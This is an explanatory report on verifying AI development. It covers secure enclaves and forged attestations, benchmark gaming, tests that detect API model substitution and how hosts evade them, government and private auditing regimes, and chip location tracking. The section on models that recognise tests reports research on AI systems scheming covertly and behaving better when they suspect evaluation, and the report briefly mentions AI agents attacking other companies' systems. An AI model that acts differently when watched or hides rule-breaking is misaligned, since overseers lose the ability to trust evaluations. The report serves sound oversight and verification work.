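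A secret test can still be a poor one. MLCommons warns that a good result on AILuminate means only that the benchmark has not found critical weaknesses, not that the model is safe. Experts wrote the questions to be clear and easy to assess, so they differ from what real users ask. The results also vary considerably, partly because an automatic system usually grades the answers. AVERI avoided that source of error by using its own staff, which limited it to a smaller test.

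The enclave prevented Google from seeing AVERI's exact questions, but it could not rule out that Google had trained on similar ones. The benchmark's categories of harm and some examples are public, so a developer could write thousands of questions in the same style and train the model to refuse them. This would be ordinary safety training if the model also refused other dangerous requests. But if it learned to recognise only the benchmark's style, its score would be misleading even though the attestation was still valid.

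Coverage is a larger problem for a verifier who wants to know what a whole data centre is doing. An attestation describes one virtual machine, and the same hardware can run another one beside it. Gloria Z imagines a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each performing $10^{15}$ operations a second, in which 1% of the capacity escapes the attestations. The hidden work would reach $10^{24}$ operations, a threshold in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, after

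$$\frac{10^{24}}{0.01\times10^{4}\times10^{15}}=10^{7}\ \text{seconds}$$

or about 116 days. Enclaves would therefore have to work together with the power meters, network taps and re-execution described in earlier sections.

### When the developer owns the building

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with cheap equipment and physical access to a server could forge attestations. The chip vendors replied that such attacks lie outside their threat model, the set of attacks a product is meant to withstand.

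The reply is reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer. Enclaves are supposed to keep out the operator's software and administrators, while the operator's locks, guards and cameras keep strangers away from the machines. A customer who rents an enclave from Google relies on Google to protect the building, and Google has a strong commercial reason to do so.

AVERI wanted to hide its questions from Google, which owned the building. The guards who protect an ordinary customer from intruders could not protect AVERI from Google, because they worked for Google. Throughout the pilot, Google had physical access, the one advantage that the vendors do not promise to defend against.

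A forged attestation would undermine both halves of a double-blind test. The evaluator would unknowingly send its questions to something other than a genuine enclave, and it could not trust the answers. Trask and colleagues argue that the guarantees hold unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer collude. The 2025 attacks show that this is too optimistic when the operator has physical access, because such an operator may not need the manufacturer's help.

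There is no sign that Google did anything of the kind. An attack on its own customer's enclave would have been a scandal, and Google would have gained only advance knowledge of a few safety questions for one of its smaller models. The incentive would be stronger if a bad result could block the release of a product worth billions, or expose a state that was breaking a treaty. The low price of the equipment would then do little to deter an attack. Gloria Z treats physical attacks as a relatively easy option for a government under a treaty, since the government would have access to its own data centres.

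Only one of the three trials put real secrets at risk, and it was the one in which the developer owned the building:

| Trial | Owner of the cloud | Companies behind the attestation | Secrets at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, 2024 | Microsoft | AMD, Nvidia, Microsoft | None |
| Attestable Audits, 2025 | Amazon | Amazon | None |
| Google pilot, 2026 | Google | Intel, Nvidia, Google | Weights and test questions |

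The simplest remedy is to run the test in a building that belongs to neither side, as in the 2024 trial. The developer would then be a threat to the evaluator only if it bribed or infiltrated the host. But the developer's weights would be in someone else's building, where the host could attempt the same attacks. That risk may be acceptable for a small model, but probably not for a developer's most valuable model, whose weights would be worth far more to a thief than any set of test questions.

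The two sides could also guard the machine together, as in Cankaya's auditing room, and a test on one GPU would need even less space. Guards and seals would add costs to a procedure that now needs only an internet connection.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on different vendors' enclave technologies, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. This makes it harder to falsify all the results but easier to steal the weights or the questions. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking each of three technologies, independently of the others. The attacker would have a 0.1% chance of breaking all three, which it must do to falsify every result. But it could steal the weights or the questions by breaking any one of them, and the chance of that is about 27%, compared with 10% for a single technology.

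A state would also object to a perfectly guarded enclave, because anyone who holds a chip's secret key, or who can certify new keys in the manufacturer's name, can produce valid attestations for software that never ran. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all headquartered in the United States. Gloria Z thinks it is probably unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on vendors from one country, and considers the origin of the keys the hardest part of the hardware to accept. Open chip designs such as OpenTitan, which Google has used in some Chromebooks, let outsiders inspect the circuits that handle the keys, but do not yet let anyone confirm that a factory followed the design or that it kept no copy of the keys.

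Model size limits all of these arrangements for now. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fitted on one GPU, but Trask and colleagues note that frontier models are growing beyond trillions of parameters and will need clusters of enclaves with encrypted connections between them, which they name as their next milestone. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned in 2024 that larger clusters create new ways for information to leak, for example through the timing of messages between GPUs. A developer whose largest models do not fit into an enclave can still give outside testers the same access as its customers, who send questions to its servers and receive answers.

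## Testing a model through an API

In April 2025, Meta released the weights of a language model called Llama 4 Maverick. At the same time, a model with almost the same name took second place on LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by having visitors vote for the better of two answers. Only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users who tried the released model soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the ranked one.

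Meta and LMArena agree on what happened. Meta had entered a version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". AiNews reports that Meta described it to TechCrunch as a chat-optimised version that also did well on LMArena. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena called it a model customised for human preference and said Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena also published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, in which the experimental model consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers (The Decoder, *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*, 2025).

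LMArena then ranked the released version of Meta's Maverick below older models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user who posted that it came 32nd.

Whether Meta broke a rule is debatable. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models. The votes were genuine, nobody altered the count, and Meta correctly labelled its entry as experimental. However, Meta did not mention that the score was for a different model from the one people could download. LMArena later changed its policies, which suggests that the old ones did not cover this case.

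### The best of 27 variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) counted as many as 27 private models from Meta on LMArena in a single month before the Llama 4 release. LMArena did not require developers to publish every model they tested, and the paper found no guarantee that the version in the ranking matched the one in the developer's public service.

A developer that tests many versions and keeps the best score benefits partly from luck. Suppose that $n$ versions are equally good, with a true score of $\mu$, and that chance moves each measured score by a typical amount $\sigma$ (the standard deviation). The best measured score is then on average

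$$\mu+c_n\,\sigma$$

where $c_n$ is 0 for one version, about 1.2 for five and about 2.0 for 27, if the errors follow a normal distribution. With a typical error of 10 points, the best of 27 identical models would appear about 20 points better than it is.

LMArena called the researchers' framing misleading because LMArena publishes a score only for the model that a developer releases. This answers part of the objection. The lucky 20 points disappear if the published score comes entirely from votes cast after the developer chose which model to release, but they remain to the extent that earlier votes count. New votes also don't help if the developer has used its private tests to learn what LMArena's voters like. The final score is then accurate for those voters, but it may be a poor guide to how useful the model is to other customers.

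### What the tester and the developer each control

Most outside testers reach a commercial model through an application programming interface, or API. Their program sends questions to the developer's servers and receives the model's answers. The tester chooses the questions, decides how to score the answers and keeps its own record of the questions and answers, but the developer controls everything that happens between receiving a question and returning an answer.

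| The developer controls | Possible effect on a test |
|---|---|
| Which model answers | The score may belong to a different model |
| The settings and any hidden instructions | The model may do better or worse than it does for customers |
| Filters on questions and answers | A refusal may come from a filter instead of the model |
| Logs of the questions | The developer can train later models on the test |

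Even an honest developer's settings can distort a result. *Best Practice*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US, warns that a model may have abilities it does not display under default settings. It therefore recommends elicitation, which means trying to bring out the model's best performance, for example by rewording the questions. If testers skip this step, they may wrongly conclude that a model cannot do something. If they fit their method too closely to one set of questions, the score may be too high.

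Filters also complicate testing, because a developer may run a separate program that blocks dangerous requests before they reach the model. A verifier who wants to know what customers can obtain should include the filter in the test. But finding out what a thief could do with stolen weights requires answers from the model alone, which the ordinary API does not provide.

The network also recommends keeping test questions private. The first test through an ordinary API exposes them, a problem that Google's double-blind pilot tried to solve.

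### Comparing answers with a reference copy

People discovered the mix-up in the Llama 4 ranking because they could download the released model and compare. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turns this kind of comparison into a statistical test. The verifier sends each question several times to both the API and its own copy of the model. Language models generate words partly at random, so the answers vary even if the two copies are identical. The test therefore checks whether the two sets of answers differ more than chance would explain.

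The measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

$$\text{MMD}^2=E[k(x,x')]+E[k(y,y')]-2E[k(x,y)]$$

$x$ and $x'$ are two answers from the API, and $y$ and $y'$ are two answers from the reference copy. $E$ is the average over many such pairs, and $k$ measures how similar two answers are, for instance by counting the positions where their characters match. If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets are as similar as answers from the same set, so the result is zero apart from chance variation.

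Take a question with the answers yes and no, and let $k$ be 1 for equal answers and 0 for different ones. Suppose that the API answers yes 90% of the time and the reference copy 70%. Two API answers agree with probability 0.82, two reference answers with probability 0.58, and one of each with probability 0.66. The squared MMD is

$$0.82+0.58-2\times0.66=0.08$$

With an average of 10 answers per question, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across many kinds of alteration. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial endpoints, each a pairing of a hosting company with one of four earlier Llama models from Meta. At 11 endpoints, the answers differed from those produced by Meta's published weights.

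The companies behind those 11 endpoints may not have cheated anyone. A host may store each weight with fewer bits to save money, add a watermark to the text or fine-tune the model, and some hosts disclose these changes to their customers. If the test had a false-alarm rate of 5%, a common choice, 31 endpoints serving unmodified models would produce one or two false alarms, so chance alone is unlikely to explain 11.

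### Substitution on a share of the requests

A company that expects tests may substitute a cheaper model on only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines this strategy, called random substitution, along with other ways a dishonest host could evade detection. It compares six detection methods, from asking the model what it is to analysing the probabilities behind its answers. Tests based only on the model's text, such as maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), worked against some of these strategies and failed against others.

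Random substitution is difficult for MMD because the signal shrinks with the square of the share. If a share $q$ of the answers comes from another model, then

$$\text{MMD}^2_{\text{mixed}}=q^2\,\text{MMD}^2_{\text{full}}$$

In the yes-or-no example, sending 10% of requests to the other model would raise the share of yes answers only from 70% to 72%. The squared MMD would fall from 0.08 to 0.0008, and the verifier would need far more answers to distinguish it from chance.

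*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a way to test whether an API is serving the same model as the verifier's reference copy. For each question, the verifier collects one answer from the API and many from the reference copy. It scores each answer by how probable its words are under the reference model, then ranks the API's answer among the others. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. With 99 reference answers, for example, the API's answer should be among the ten lowest about 10% of the time. If that happens for 30% of the questions, it indicates that the API is serving a different model.

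The design runs most of the computation on the verifier's own computer and needs few paid requests. Its questions are also meant to be indistinguishable from ordinary traffic, because a host that recognises a test could answer it with the genuine model and serve everyone else a cheaper one. No analysis of the test answers would then detect the substitution.

Honest services also differ in permitted ways, so a test that requires an exact match would flag many of them. *API-TAIL* (2026) uses a null hypothesis that covers a family of acceptable services, including those with different temperatures, the setting that controls how random the choice of words is. It then examines the tails of the likelihood distribution, where the most unusual answers are.

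Unusual answers can reveal a partial substitution more quickly than averages can. Suppose, as an invented example, that one in five of the substitute's answers contains something the declared model would almost never write. If 10% of requests go to the substitute, 2% of all answers give it away. The chance that 300 requests include at least one such answer is

$$1-0.98^{300}\approx99.8\%$$

In tests on real services for two families of models, *API-TAIL* detected 10% substitution with a few hundred requests. It met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 honest services. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if these 26 are typical, up to 11% of other honest services could fail the criterion (at 95% confidence). A regulator planning to test hundreds of services would want a larger trial first.

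### Reference weights and token probabilities

All three tests compare the API with a reference copy of the model. If the model's weights are published, anyone with a suitable GPU can run that copy. Only the developer has the weights of a closed commercial model, so an outside tester cannot apply these methods to it. The tests are therefore much better for checking a cloud company that hosts someone else's model than for checking a developer that serves its own.

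A regulator could ask the developer to deposit a copy of the weights, but the regulator would then have to protect them from theft. Attestable Audits, by Schnabl and colleagues, describes signed answers that make the deposit unnecessary, because a secure enclave compares the model's hash with the one recorded during the test. A tester with only API access can still save the model's answers and repeat the questions later. This may reveal that the developer has changed the model, but not whether the first version was the one the tester was supposed to test.

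Some APIs also return token probabilities, the numbers from which the model chose each word fragment. These allow a more sensitive comparison, because two models can both answer "yes" when one gave it a probability of 70% and the other 90%. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that analysing token probabilities gives stronger guarantees than analysing text. The verifier still has to allow for rounding differences between GPUs, as when re-running training logs. A more serious weakness is that the company decides whether to disclose the probabilities, and the study lists limiting such information as one way to evade an audit.

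### Models that recognise a test

Even if an API serves exactly the declared model, with no hidden settings, test results can be misleading because the model may behave better whenever a question looks like a test. Substitution tests can't detect this. They check whether two copies of a model respond in the same way to the same questions, and identical copies would both behave better on the same ones. In that case the developer hasn't deceived anyone and may not know that there is a problem.

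As an invented example, suppose that a model gives dangerous help in response to 5% of certain requests from real users. It recognises 80% of a tester's requests as a test and always refuses those. The tester then sees dangerous help in only

$$0.20\times5\%=1\%$$

of cases. More questions of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the 1%, without bringing it any closer to the 5%.

In 2025, models could already distinguish many tests from real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test as more likely to be a test than a random piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

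Models can behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) studied covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, in OpenAI's models. After special training, the rate of covert actions for the o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and experiments showed that this awareness itself reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear when the model believes the situation is real.

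More realistic questions make a test harder to recognize, whether for a model or a dishonest host. Another approach is to interfere with the model's ability to recognize tests. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed the internal activity that represents being in a test, and the model then misbehaved more often in some cases. A tester cannot repeat this experiment through an ordinary API because it involves changing the model's calculations while it runs. The tester needs access to the weights or must have the developer run the experiment.

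### The EU's power to request access

The EU can legally demand more access than an ordinary customer gets. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models, may evaluate a model, either to check compliance or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code.

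An implementing regulation from the European Commission sets out the procedure, including the means of access, the selection of experts and the protection of confidential information. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The law firm CMS noted that the draft would let the Commission require access to model weights and to the infrastructure that hosts the model. In principle, this access would be enough to compare the model served through a public API with the developer's stored weights, or to study how a model represents a test.

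The European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing a request for information, so staying silent to avoid scrutiny can be expensive.

The AI Office first formally used these powers on 24 August, when it sent requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risks (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The replies are self-reports, though companies that give false answers now face a legal risk.

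After AI agents attacked other companies' systems, a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could evaluate models and demand that providers reduce risks. In extreme cases, it could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

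### Voluntary testing in the United States and the UK

American and British government testers depend on developers' cooperation. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, announced in May 2026 that it would evaluate models before release. CGTN (2026) reported that CAISI's partnerships are based on agreements from Joe Biden's presidency that the Trump administration renegotiated.

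An executive order followed in June. It gives the government up to 30 days of access to certain advanced models before the developer releases them to other trusted partners, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14. The final version treats providing this access as voluntary, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

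How long testers have access to a model affects which tests they can run. Automated questions may take only hours to run, but elicitation involves repeated attempts, and testers may have to develop new questions if a model has abilities that the old ones don't cover. The type of access matters at least as much, and outsiders know little about it. The government finished its framework for the reviews by the 1 August deadline but would not comment on whether it planned to publish the framework, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

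In the UK, the AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, also tests models under voluntary agreements. In late 2024, it and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. A developer that wants a voluntary tester's advice may give it very good access. But developers with something to hide have the most reason to decline testing, and a voluntary tester, unlike the EU, cannot fine them for declining.

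### Six companies and the auditors they will hire

Private auditors are about to join the government testers. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that describes four layers of control. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists them:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use.
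2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the response.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. It had no deadlines until early December, when the White House published those it had agreed with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX (Elon Musk had signed for xAI). Each company is to hire an external auditor, set up an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

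The deadlines allow the auditor to start a month before the company has the standards it is supposed to meet. The company writes these internal standards itself, so an auditor could confirm that the company follows them without assessing whether they are strict enough.

Neither the four layers nor the deadlines mention a right to see weights, training logs or source code, or to test a model without its filters. The external auditor has to assess whether the company's controls work, but its access will depend on each contract. Two companies could both truthfully say they had hired an external auditor, even if one gave its auditor a desk in the building and access to unreleased models while the other offered documents, interviews and the public API.

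The commitment to hire an auditor also implies that the company chooses and pays the auditor. This is normal in financial auditing, where professional rules are supposed to keep the auditor independent. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) objects that the accord has no such rules and does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditing firm might assess controls that it had helped to design, or accept a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks.

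Desai proposes that auditors meet minimum qualifications, disclose business relationships, publish their methods and have their work independently reviewed. Her company, Schellman, sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from rules that require accreditation, but her description of the gap is consistent with what the White House has published. AVERI, the nonprofit in the Google pilot, avoids some conflicts of interest by taking no money from frontier AI companies, so others have to pay for its work.

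### Perplexity as a limit on capability

Even an independent auditor with complete access needs to measure the right thing. A rule that limited how capable models may become, for example, would need a number in which to set the limit. One candidate is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

The text has $N$ tokens, and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to token $i$ before seeing it. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one in eight, the perplexity is 8, as if the model had been choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity means better prediction.

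Perplexity is useful to a verifier because it is a single number, it needs no human graders, and anyone with the weights and the text can recalculate it. But an API that returns only answers does not reveal the probabilities needed to calculate it, so most outsiders would have to accept the developer's figure.

A model's perplexity also depends on details that a rule would have to specify. For example, companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same passage the same overall probability, $e^{-500}$. If one model divides the passage into 250 tokens, its perplexity is $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. If the other uses 200 tokens, its perplexity is $e^{2.5}$, or about 12.2. Averaging per character instead of per token removes this difference, but the parties would still have to agree on the text and keep it out of the training data.

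A more basic problem is that predicting text well is only part of what makes a model capable. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at writing software or doing research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could therefore comply with a limit on perplexity while increasing the abilities the limit was supposed to restrain, and the limit would give it a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning.

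Under such a limit, a developer would want its model to appear less capable, whereas on LMArena it wants a high score. Elicitation would matter much more, because nobody inside the company would have a reason to bring out the model's best performance. Running the measurement in an enclave or at a government institute would prevent the developer from misreporting the number, but it would not help if two models with the same perplexity had very different abilities. Developers would not be neutral judges of how to define a limit that applies to them. But outside researchers could use models with published weights to check how closely perplexity corresponds to performance on difficult tasks.

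### From a few cents to a team of specialists

Checking which model an API serves is cheap. *API-TAIL* reports that the requests cost cents and that scoring the answers took a few minutes on a GPU. Excluding staff time, a thousand such checks would probably cost less than one of the laboratory current probes described earlier.

Testing what a model can do costs more, though the requests may still be a minor expense. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would cost $100. Running the test under 20 different settings to bring out the model's best performance would cost $2,000. Human work is the larger cost. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to inspect questions by hand where possible and to check automatic scoring against human judgements on a sample. It expects that outside evaluators will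 often be short of resources, and considers it an open question whether using cheaper tests that need less computing is good practice.

Deeper access requires more hardware, security and specialists. If an evaluation without filters used 64 GPUs for two weeks at an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the computing would cost about $65,000. The salaries of the people who designed and ran it could easily exceed that. The developer also has to prepare its systems for outsiders and protect its weights while they work. Desai warns that assessments could become too expensive for smaller developers, which would leave part of the market unchecked.

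For the EU, the number of qualified people may be a tighter limit than money. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect. That is about an eighth the size of the IAEA's core group of inspectors. If each evaluation took six people two months and the staff did nothing else, the unit could complete 36 a year.

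## Checking where the chips are

The EU's evaluators can test a model only if they know it exists, and the instruments in the earlier sections similarly cannot reveal a data centre that is missing from the verifier's list. A current probe goes on a particular cable, a network tap on a particular link, and a power meter on a building whose address the verifier knows. A training log covers only declared runs.

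A lot of chips may be missing from such lists. Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is roughly 2% of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide in the estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite. But even a small part of it would be enough for a large training run. If each chip managed 400 trillion useful operations a second, about what an H100 achieves in training, 1% of the smuggled chips could reach the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations in

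$$\frac{10^{25}}{4{,}500\times4\times10^{14}}\approx5.6\times10^{6}\ \text{seconds}$$

or about 64 days.

The smuggling estimate is very uncertain. Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, who says that indictments and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes. Together, these give a minimum for the amount smuggled. The true total is twice what investigators have found if half of all smuggling remains hidden, and ten times as much if 90% does.

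### What the Chip Security Act would require

Since 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. However, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Bloomberg reported that more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

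The Chip Security Act is a bill meant to close this gap. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and a bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced a House version the same month, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Its main provisions are:

- **Verification.** Covered chips that companies export, or transfer within a foreign country, must have a "chip security mechanism" that makes it possible to check whether someone has illegally diverted them.
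- **Deadline.** The Commerce Department must impose this requirement within a year of the bill becoming law, using techniques that are feasible at the time of enactment.
- **Reporting.** Exporters must report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use.
- **No kill switch.** The bill does not require any mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation.

The first two provisions come from the version a House committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the reporting duty in the bill as introduced, and CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, quotes the clause on kill switches.

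The bill is an export-control measure, so it would leave large gaps for a verifier of AI development. It would not help find an undeclared data centre that a US developer had built in the US, and it would not track the chips that China makes for itself.

In late 2026, supporters tried to pass the Act as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). A senior House Republican released the defence bill's text on 8 December. It includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026), and the House could vote on it that week. The requirements were not yet law, and they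 may differ from the March version. If the bill becomes law at the end of December 2026 and keeps the one-year deadline, the tracking rule would be due by the end of 2027.

### Inspections, company statements and signals

MIT Technology Review described three ways to track chips under the draft Act: facility inspections, company attestations, and signals that chips send back. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the article. According to Rehman, the Commerce Department would decide which method to require, and one method would be enough.

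An inspector can take serial numbers from the sales records and ask to see those chips. If 200 of the 10,000 chips a customer bought have gone elsewhere, checking 149 randomly chosen serial numbers gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip, according to the IAEA's sampling formula. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, objects that the bill calls only for "periodic" inspections. A site that knows the date in advance can prepare, so Rehman wants inspections to be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear safeguards.

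A company attestation is the company's own statement of where its chips are, unlike the hardware-signed attestations in the section on enclaves. It is probably the cheapest method, but it relies on the self-reporting that outside measurement is supposed to replace. The company may face penalties for a false statement, but only if someone discovers by other means that it is false.

The third method, ping-based location verification, checks a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. It is the hardest method to circumvent, according to MIT Technology Review.

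### What a 10-millisecond reply shows

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. A server at a known location, called a landmark, sends a message to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip replies, using a secret key to prove its identity.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks that it came from the right chip.
4. The verifier converts the delay into a maximum distance.

As with an enclave's attestation, a new random number in the message would rule out a reply prepared in advance.

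No message can travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 km a second. The message has to travel to the chip and back, so if $t$ is the round-trip time and $c$ is the speed of light, the chip's distance $d$ from the server is at most

$$d\le\frac{ct}{2}$$

For a round trip of 10 milliseconds, this gives

$$d\le\frac{300{,}000\times0.010}{2}=1{,}500\ \text{km}$$

The real distance is usually much shorter. Light travels through glass fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, cables rarely run straight, and the chip needs time to produce its signature, all of which add to the delay.

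If the landmark is in Singapore, more than 2,000 km from mainland China, a 10-millisecond reply shows that the chip is not on the mainland. But the chip could be as far away as Jakarta or Bangkok. Even a 1-millisecond reply would only place it within 150 km of Singapore, an area that includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia.

A slow reply is much less informative. If a congested network delayed an honest chip's reply to 20 milliseconds, the limit would rise to 3,000 km, which includes southern China. The verifier couldn't confirm that the chip was outside China, but it would have no evidence of smuggling. It can send more pings and use the fastest reply, or add landmarks in other cities and find the area that falls within all their limits. If a chip doesn't reply at all, the ping gives no limit, and the chip may be broken, in storage or in another country.

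Timing-based location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to a CSET figure that Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) takes from a Tech Times article. Light travels 32 km and back in about 0.2 milliseconds, so small timing errors affect the result. The method therefore can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres.

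Outdoors, GPS is more precise than a ping, but its signals are easy to fake and too weak to pass through the walls of a data centre, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A ping is harder to fake because no signal can travel faster than light, but it locates only the device that holds the key. An attacker with enough money and skill could still fake a permitted location, according to Voltgrid News.

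A correct location also doesn't show who is using the chip. A customer in China could rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet without moving it. According to a former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld, the defence bill would separately have the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. To learn what the chip is doing, a verifier would still need activity counters or one of the other instruments described earlier.

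### CSET's assessment

In September 2026, Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a detailed comparison of location checks. They judged five kinds of method by whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

| Method | CSET's judgement |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Meets all four criteria |
| Geolocation, including pings, GPS and analysis of network connections | Only pings meet all four |
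| Chips sent in by post for inspection | Not secure enough |
| Inspection by video | Not secure enough |
| Inventory software | Not secure enough |

To compare costs, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how many diverted chips each of the two acceptable methods would detect. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. The result is strong within the model, but every scenario shares the model's structure, so simulating many of them does not replace a field trial. The researchers still want inspectors to follow up suspicious results.

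CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial". *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, was more optimistic. It estimated that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, about the price of 33 GPUs at $30,000 each. The software may well cost less than the staff a working system also needs to keep records and investigate leads.

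The records matter because a verifier can recognize a suspicious location only if it knows where the chip should be. CSET therefore recommends making one body responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after several resales. This could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET also recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark servers. Companies would choose their own methods at first, and BIS could require a specific one after a testing period.

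CSET expects the system to improve enforcement by generating leads and making smuggling more expensive. Feldgoise says it is impossible to know how much smuggling those extra costs would deter. The report also warns that the method has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention.

### The dispute over feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

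Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review in an interview published on 12 November 2026 that Nvidia took a different position in private. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), Foster said that Nvidia's reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". He added that the company never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment. The later news reports repeat Foster's account without independently confirming it.

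Foster has an interest in presenting his bill as practical, but other evidence makes his account plausible. Transformer reports that Nvidia says its GPUs can already gather the telemetry that pings would need. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* reports that a small team demonstrated ping-based location on an H100 in a few weeks with off-the-shelf software. In principle, software like this could also locate chips that have already left the United States.

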